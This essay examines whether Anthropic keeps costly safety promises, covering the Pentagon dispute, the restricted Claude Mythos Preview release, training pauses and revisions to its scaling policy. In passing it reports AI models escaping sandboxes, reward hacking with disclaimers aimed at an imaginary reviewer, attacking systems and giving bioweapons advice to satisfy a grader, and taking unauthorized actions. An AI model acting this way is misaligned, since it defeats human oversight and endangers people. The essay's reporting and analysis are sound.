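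Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of its reliability because OpenAI, which had a similar incentive to appear responsible, chose to sign. Suppose, as a guess, that 60% of reliable companies and 20% to 25% of unreliable ones would have refused in Anthropic's position. A reader who started at even odds would then be about 71% to 75% confident that Anthropic is reliable. The guess for unreliable companies is as high as 20% to 25% because Anthropic might have lost staff and customers if it had given in, and it may have expected to win in court.

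### Firmness about use and firmness about catastrophic risk

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say it reveals little about the promises that matter most. Anthropic was deciding how one customer could use a model it had already built. It didn't have to delay a release, stop training a model or let a competitor get ahead in research, and it could go on selling the same model to everyone else. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause the same week it defied Hegseth.

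The two decisions make sense together if Anthropic cares about misuse but isn't prepared to fall behind in developing AI. Losing the Pentagon as a customer might have cost it a few per cent of its revenue, and perhaps 16% if things went badly, while a long pause could have taken away most of its future. Being unwilling to accept the larger loss wouldn't make its acceptance of the smaller one insincere.

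The objection is slightly too strong, though. Anthropic argued in part that its technology wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, which is a safety judgement. Amodei also regards AI-powered dictatorship as one of the technology's great dangers, and preventing mass surveillance directly reduces that danger. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will defend restrictions on dangerous uses against a customer who can hurt it. That should make us more confident that it would, for instance, refuse to remove its protections against biological weapons for a large customer, though nobody has publicly offered it enough money to test this.

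Keeping the two restrictions has also become riskier for Anthropic. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, the Pentagon can treat safety training and limits on use as a supply chain risk even when the supplier means no harm. In February Anthropic could hope that the courts would reject that idea. If it kept the same restrictions in a future negotiation, it would know much better what it could lose.

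## Models held back and work paused

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and paused some training and testing that summer. It doesn't appear to have promised any of this beforehand. The Pentagon dispute concerned one customer's use of models already on sale, whereas withholding a model affects every customer, and pausing work on the next one gives competitors time to catch up.

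### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

Amodei gave a more dramatic account on a podcast in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race, and called the decision "very commercially expensive". The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But both date from after ChatGPT's success, so neither shows what Anthropic expected to give up when it made the decision.

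The lost sales were probably small. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, so another six months at that rate would have brought in about $20 million. The consumer market could have been worth far more. ChatGPT became the chatbot most people knew, while about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If launching first had offered even a 5% chance of a consumer business worth $100 billion, the expected loss would be $5 billion.

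Hardly anyone would have used numbers like those in 2022, though. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview. Anthropic was a young research company, and running a public chatbot would have taken staff and computing capacity away from its research. A start-up that cared only about profit might have waited too, although it would have had good reason to show the model to investors.

CSET took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. CSET was right that Anthropic lost something by waiting that it couldn't recover later. But the foreseeable loss was much smaller than the eventual one, and Anthropic had strong practical reasons to wait, so the delay is only modest evidence of restraint.

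### An alleged promise to stay behind the frontier

Some people believed that Anthropic would keep letting other companies set the pace. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses its leaders of repeatedly giving early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Defenders reply that Anthropic had said something closer to "stay on the frontier", and that Claude 3 did little better than the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks and worse than a later version.

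Anthropic wrote in *Core views* that it had to make every effort to avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, but that safety researchers couldn't work only with systems "far behind the frontier". A reader could reasonably have taken this to mean that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without leading. But the passage sets no limit on how capable Anthropic's models could be, so no particular release could clearly contradict it.

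The forum post also argues that the document committed Anthropic to behave as if making AI safe might prove extremely hard. Anthropic did write that it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" unless it had enough evidence to the contrary, and suggested that even a scenario nearly that bad could call for halting AI progress. But a company can accept that disaster is possible and still decide almost anything about what to release.

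Outsiders can't check what impression Anthropic's leaders gave investors or recruits in private. If the leaders knowingly misled them, that would be a serious failure of honesty, but the evidence would have to come from the people they spoke to.

### Claude Mythos Preview

*The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, points out that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model most customers couldn't buy. Anthropic said it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. It was mainly worried about cybersecurity. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. According to The Next Web, an early version escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, during one test and emailed the supervising researcher to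 report its success.

Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft
- Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA
- Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation

More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

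Limiting access protects the public only if the company can enforce the limits. Anthropic needed an outside tip to discover that a few contractors were using the model without permission.

The RSP didn't require Anthropic to withhold the model. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of the system card, describes the decision as a separate judgement about cyber risk. This makes the decision more clearly voluntary, but it also shows a weakness in the policy, since Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without violating the RSP.

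### From restricted to general release

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to all users once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other AI developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

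The two June statements are hard to reconcile completely. Part of the explanation may be that on 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable 5's were strong and deliberately imprecise. They sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones. Anthropic says it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, by moving staff from other teams.

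Outside tests partly supported the decision. One partner asked Fable 5 directly for help with cyberattacks, sometimes using one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model never complied. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing. Anthropic probably met the condition it had set in April, but the condition was vague and Anthropic itself judged whether it had done so.

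### How much revenue the restriction delayed

The release of Fable 5 came 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. According to InterCapital, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $30 billion early in the second quarter to $47 billion in late May. At the midpoint of $38.5 billion, Anthropic would have earned about $6.6 billion in those 63 days. The revenue it delayed depends on how much more it would have earned if everyone could have bought Mythos Preview:

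| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in revenue from a general release | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Revenue delayed over 63 days | $130 million | $330 million | $1 billion |
| Profit delayed, if serving customers used up half the revenue | $65 million | $165 million | $500 million |

The percentages are guesses. The low case assumes most buyers would have switched from another Claude model, and the high case assumes many would have come from competitors or greatly increased their spending. Some customers would have spent the money later, so the permanent loss was probably smaller. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic could have released the model safely enough on 7 April to avoid a backlash, which is doubtful.

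The credits add less than their face value of $100 million suggests. At the second quarter's average rate, Anthropic earned that much in about 19 hours. It also valued the credits at Mythos Preview's price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). Fable 5, a comparable or slightly stronger model, cost $10 and $50, and at those prices the same usage would have been worth $40 million.

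Anthropic could still use the model in its own work. *Claude Mythos Preview*, from the same set of third-party notes, records that staff had an early version from 24 February, 15 weeks before ordinary customers could buy a model of this class.

### Capacity, serving costs and publicity

Anthropic was probably short of computing capacity that spring. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that demand had strained Anthropic's supply and that the company was renting a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's businesses. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary, puts the reported price of Anthropic's contract with Musk's company xAI at $1.25 billion a month. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity.

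A shortage of computing capacity reduces the cost of withholding Mythos Preview, because Anthropic could use the same computers to serve other paying customers. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic favoured organisations that maintain critical software when it chose partners. It could have rationed capacity by raising the price or opening a waiting list. A shortage also makes the free credits more expensive, since Anthropic could have sold that capacity.

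The capacity limits may have been flexible too. Willison (2026) thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions untenable. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans from 20 July. It may have obtained more computers by then, but OpenAI's launch seems to have led it to reconsider how much capacity it could spare.

High serving costs explain Mythos Preview's price better than its restricted release, because Anthropic could have offered the model to anyone willing to pay. Still, if it cost much more to run than Fable 5, Anthropic had a commercial reason to wait for the cheaper model. The price isn't a reliable guide to the cost, since Anthropic may have set it high partly to limit demand. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a lower price of $8 and $40 for a later model, so prices for models of this kind continued to fall.

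The publicity was clearly valuable. A model too dangerous to sell draws lasting attention to the company that made it, and the partners included some of the world's largest software buyers. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes part of Anthropic's growth to Mythos. If the attention raised revenue by only 1% in the second and third quarters, the extra $286 million or so would offset most of the middle estimate.

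Anthropic can't have invented the danger for publicity. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a leaked draft that warned of models able to exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The draft is weak evidence because Anthropic wrote it as a blog post, but partners also found thousands of serious flaws, which is more convincing.

Self-protection is probably the strongest commercial explanation. If criminals had used Mythos Preview to shut down a hospital network, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits, new restrictions and a loss of customers. A profit-seeking company might therefore also have delayed the release, though perhaps for less time and without giving away so much usage. It seems reasonable to guess that a reliable company would have been about twice as likely as an unreliable one to do what Anthropic did.

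Even so, the restriction was a precaution against misuse and did little to slow competition between AI companies. Anthropic had recognised in 2023 that demonstrations of advanced capabilities could themselves cause harm, yet when it withheld the model in 2026, it told everyone, including its competitors, how large an advance it had made.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 19 days in June because of a US export control order. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

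The government didn't order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but keeping the models online without a way to check nationality would have risked breaking the law. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling the models and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible.

The government forced the suspension, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic's objection isn't evidence of recklessness either, since the safeguards may well have been adequate and the company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before it lifted the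 remaining controls.

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and give it computing capacity for research. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to please the government then. Future releases will show whether it keeps the promise of early access.

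### Training and testing paused in 2026

Anthropic's voluntary pauses mostly concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. An environment consists of a task, the tools the model can use and the method of scoring. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might pass an automatic test of its code without fixing the problem.

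Anthropic described several interruptions in its post of 31 August:

| When work stopped or changed | What Anthropic did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview | Resumed from an earlier version after changing the environments |
| April | Froze changes to its production training environments for about a month | Rebuilt the system and fixed faulty environments before using them again |
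| Early April | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features | Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer |
| After the July incidents | Paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Had resumed them by 31 August under stricter rules |
| After the July incidents | Briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations | Was running them again by 31 August |
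| After the July incidents | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks | Had resumed most reinforcement learning by 31 August, but some environments remained paused |

In February, staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained the model on its written reasoning, which might teach it to hide its thinking. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings.

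Anthropic later tested how much this mattered by training a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to improve its score. It was also willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It had behaved much better before this training. The experiment supports Anthropic's view that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour, so fixing them was useful safety work.

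But the work was also commercially useful. Customers don't want a programming assistant that cheats on its tests, so even a company with no interest in safety would fix its training environments. Security protects Anthropic's models and its customers' data. According to Gizmodo, the reassignment began around the time Anthropic said it wouldn't publicly release Mythos, when the company had just become a more attractive target for hackers.

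The reassignment had a real but affordable cost. If 150 engineers spent two to three months on it, and each cost $1 million a year including shares, their time cost $25 million to $38 million. Anthropic earned that in about five to seven hours in the second quarter. The features they would otherwise have built might have been worth more, but nobody outside the company can estimate their value.

The summer training pause could have cost more if it delayed a new model. If delaying all new models costs at most $400 million a week, and pausing only the higher-risk work causes a tenth of that delay (a guess), a three-week pause would cost up to $120 million. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described the pauses, so they had no obvious effect on its launches.

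### Comparing Anthropic's pauses with OpenAI's

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 18 August). OpenAI also said that a significant number of tasks involving its Astra models would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. It gave priority to moving safety and alignment work.

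Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a training pause, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) made the same comparison. Anthropic may have decided to pause before it knew what OpenAI would do, but it told the public almost two weeks later. The two companies stopped different kinds of work, so it is hard to say which gave up more. Both were responding to embarrassing incidents and had good reason to prevent another. The summer pauses therefore do little to distinguish Anthropic from its closest competitor.

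The work in February and April is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic did it before any public scandal forced it to. But outsiders learned the details mainly from a post in which Anthropic was defending its record after the July incidents. Its reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty environments, and Anthropic had given too little attention to evaluations run by outside companies, where those incidents occurred. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe.

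## Promises changed before they had to be paid for

Anthropic doesn't appear to have promised any of the pauses it took in 2026. In 2023 it promised a different pause, which would apply whenever its models outgrew its safeguards, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it had to keep it. A company that can rewrite its promises can drop the difficult ones in time, so a list of those it kept may make it look more reliable than it is.

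### How withdrawals flatter a record

Suppose a company makes ten promises. Eight cost little to keep, and it keeps them. The other two would be expensive, so it withdraws them before they come due. It has kept 100% of the promises that came due, but only 80% of those it made.

The gap is much larger if we count money instead of promises. If each cheap promise costs $1 million to keep and each expensive one costs $100 million, the company promised to give up $208 million and gave up $8 million, or about 4%.

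An unreliable company can avoid ever breaking a promise by withdrawing the burdensome ones before they come due. Its record on the remaining promises will then be as perfect as a reliable company's, so that record can't be used to distinguish them. Which promises each company withdrew, and when, is better evidence of its reliability.

Withdrawing a promise is still better than breaking it. Some promises turn out to be pointless or harmful, and a company that announces a change early gives people who relied on the promise time to react. But a count of the promises a company has made should still include the ones it withdrew.

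### Three promises that changed

Anthropic changed three important promises in its safety policy between March 2025 and February 2026:

| Subject | Old wording | New wording | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the next safety level | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | Anthropic will reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | 31 March 2025 |
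| Protecting models from theft | ASL-3 security explicitly excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" | 14 May 2025 |
| Pausing | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fall behind | It recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | 24 February 2026 |

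In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 protections, so that it would know in advance what would make a model too dangerous for those protections. Anthropic dropped this promise 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels.

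Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change on the day Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but that policy lacked the detailed tests Anthropic had promised. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, though Obsolete found that the main version history on Anthropic's website didn't explicitly mention it.

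Anthropic could argue that the old promise never applied, because the company used the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model needed them. The promise was also fairly cheap. Ten researchers spending three months writing the tests, at $1 million a year each, would have cost $2.5 million, or about seven hours of revenue that quarter. Unless the work would have delayed Opus 4, this isn't an example of a company dropping its most expensive promises. But it still doesn't reflect well on Anthropic, since a reliable company should rarely need to drop an easy promise shortly before it applies.

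Anthropic changed the security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. It no longer had to protect its models against a skilled employee trying to steal one, or against any employee working for a foreign government. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal a model that they didn't affect the risk much.

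The argument is reasonable, but a single thief could publish a stolen model and give everyone a copy without safeguards. When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, it met a security standard that it had narrowed the week before, and outsiders can't tell whether it could have met the previous one.

### The promise to pause

The pause was the most important of the three promises. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". It also recommended that companies tie their ability to train and release models directly to meeting safety deadlines.

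In its first policy, Anthropic had already rejected the argument it later used to drop the promise. It wrote in a footnote on defining the safety levels that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Version 2 of the policy added an exception to the promise, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. But in May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can go ahead even if it is the first to reach a dangerous threshold, unless it has a clear lead or its competitors all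 have strong protections.

Anthropic had a good idea of what keeping the old promise would require. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, worked on the revision. He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He didn't think Anthropic could meet the security requirements in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or making security such a priority that it had a similar effect.

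This is the clearest case of the selection effect in Anthropic's record. The company withdrew its most demanding promise when its leaders thought they might soon have to act on it. It had neither kept nor broken the promise, so a count of kept and broken promises would leave it out.

### The case for rewriting the pledge

Karnofsky begins his defence by arguing that Anthropic had the right to revise the policy. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the policy would "evolve over time", and he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He never considered a voluntary pause one of the policy's main goals, and he wishes the original version hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

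Anthropic had the right to revise the promise, but that made it weaker evidence of reliability from the start. A promise that a company can cancel when it becomes a burden mostly shows what the company intended when making it. The procedure for changes adds little assurance, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them and the board approves them. The board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but doesn't need its approval.

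Many people also understood the promise as stronger than Karnofsky did. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Outsiders can't check those conversations, but Anthropic publicly described the policy as unilateral, which supports his reading.

Karnofsky also argues that a lone pause might not make anyone safer. He believes some competitors would treat it as an opportunity and might find it easier to raise money and recruit. Anthropic could also lose influence, because other companies are more likely to listen to a company that is winning when it proposes a joint slowdown. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could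 Afford*.

Whether they are right depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies together create a 4% risk of catastrophe and that Anthropic accounts for one percentage point of it. If Anthropic stopped, the risk from the other companies would have to rise by a third, from 3% to 4%, to cancel the benefit. That is possible if Anthropic's safety research and example make its competitors much more careful, but it is a large effect to assume.

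Karnofsky also says the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement about risk. If admitting that a model is dangerous would force the company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that it is safe. This is a good argument for separating risk assessments from their consequences. It also suggests that the old promise might have failed even if Anthropic had never rewritten it.

These arguments may justify the revision, but the evidence that keeping the promise would have provided is still missing. An investor, regulator or employee judging whether Anthropic will keep promises that require sacrifice should still count this one as withdrawn.

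Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model. But he argues that promises that were at least somewhat binding, and a record of treating breaches as serious, had improved safety and helped similar policies spread. Such promises can help even if some of them are unwise, because staff who believe that missing a safety target will delay a launch or embarrass the company have a reason to meet it.

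Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks are stronger than they would have been without something like the old policy, because it made teams across the company cooperate on them. He thinks published goals can have the same effect if they are ambitious but achievable. Mowshowitz doubts that goals alone will create as much pressure, and he is probably right about the most expensive work, where the temptation to miss a goal is strongest.

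### Does Anthropic keep only what it can afford?

Tech Trenches compares the history of Anthropic's pause pledge with the company's valuation. Anthropic made the pledge when the company was worth about $4 billion, still had it in September 2025 at $183 billion, and removed it at $380 billion. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic dropped its strongest promise once it became a competitive disadvantage, but doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change.

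A pause would have cost Anthropic far more in 2026 than in 2023, though it also had far more money to cover the loss. Half a year of revenue was about $20 million in 2023 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 800 times as much. Anthropic wouldn't have lost all of that by pausing, but a promise that grows more expensive as the company succeeds is especially likely to be withdrawn.

The argument is more useful as a prediction that Anthropic will rewrite a promise once keeping it would require a large sacrifice. Otherwise it can't be disproved, because any promise Anthropic keeps can be counted as one that was easy to keep. The Pentagon refusal is a good test because the government was demanding that kind of rewrite. Amodei refused two days after the revised safety policy took effect. According to Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, staff had seen drafts of a similar policy for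 at least three months, so the revision wasn't a response to the government's ultimatum.

The refusal disproves the strongest version of the prediction, which is that Anthropic rewrites every promise that becomes expensive. Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though doing so brought immediate losses that it could easily have avoided.

But the refusal is consistent with a weaker version of that claim, that Anthropic withdraws promises only when they threaten its place among the leading companies. The expected loss from refusing was perhaps 3% of Anthropic's revenue, much less than a long pause could have cost. Even in this case, it kept only the restrictions it considered most important.

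If a reliable company was half as likely as an unreliable one to withdraw the pledge, which is a guess, the withdrawal alone would lower the probability that Anthropic is reliable from 50% to 33%. The refusal, with the likelihood ratio of 2.4 to 3 suggested earlier, would then raise it to between 55% and 60%.

Amodei has since written that "at many points" Anthropic gave up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

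### What still depends on competitors

The current policy contains two promises to delay development. One applies when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model. The other applies when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would delay until it had matched their precautions.

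One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If five relevant competitors each had an independent 80% chance of having strong protections, the chance that all five did would be 33%. For the promise to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them. The most likely situation is that several companies are close together and at least one is careless, in which case neither promise applies.

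In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This makes clear that the policy allows Anthropic to pause unilaterally, but nobody could show that it had failed to strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic has also changed the definition of "highly capable", which triggers both promises. Under the February definition, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since July, faster progress counts only if the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. The July change made it easier for Anthropic to say it hadn't crossed the threshold, even after METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

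Anthropic took a similar position on slowing the whole industry. In June 2026 it said the world should be able to slow AI development temporarily, but only with international coordination and ways to verify that everyone was complying (GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for regulation and, until that is in place, voluntary cooperation between AI companies under a legal waiver from the US government (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but not to doing any of the rest alone.

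Anthropic therefore broke no promise by continuing to compete. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* reported that the company was considering a release to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as taking the same position. In it, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", Yeni Şafak reported. But Anthropic also disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay training a new model by more than a month to better protect the model from theft.

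Amodei gave more details on 30 November in the second part of his essay, which Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

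This is the best evidence that Anthropic will slow down without waiting for its competitors. If delaying all new models costs at most $400 million a week, a six-week delay would cost at most $2.4 billion. The real cost is probably much lower, because Anthropic still sells its existing models and may make up some of the lost time later.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides when its preparations are good enough. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's evaluators inside the company might be able to confirm the delay. But Anthropic hadn't promised the delay and chose its length, so the delay is weak evidence of whether it would accept an open-ended pause.

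Amodei also announced a new rule that applies whatever competitors do. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. He wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own rule requires.

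The rule is specific enough that Anthropic could break it, although Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't say who will check the 14 days. The rule should apply when Anthropic finishes training its next frontier model. Amodei calls it an experiment, which leaves Anthropic free to end it before then.
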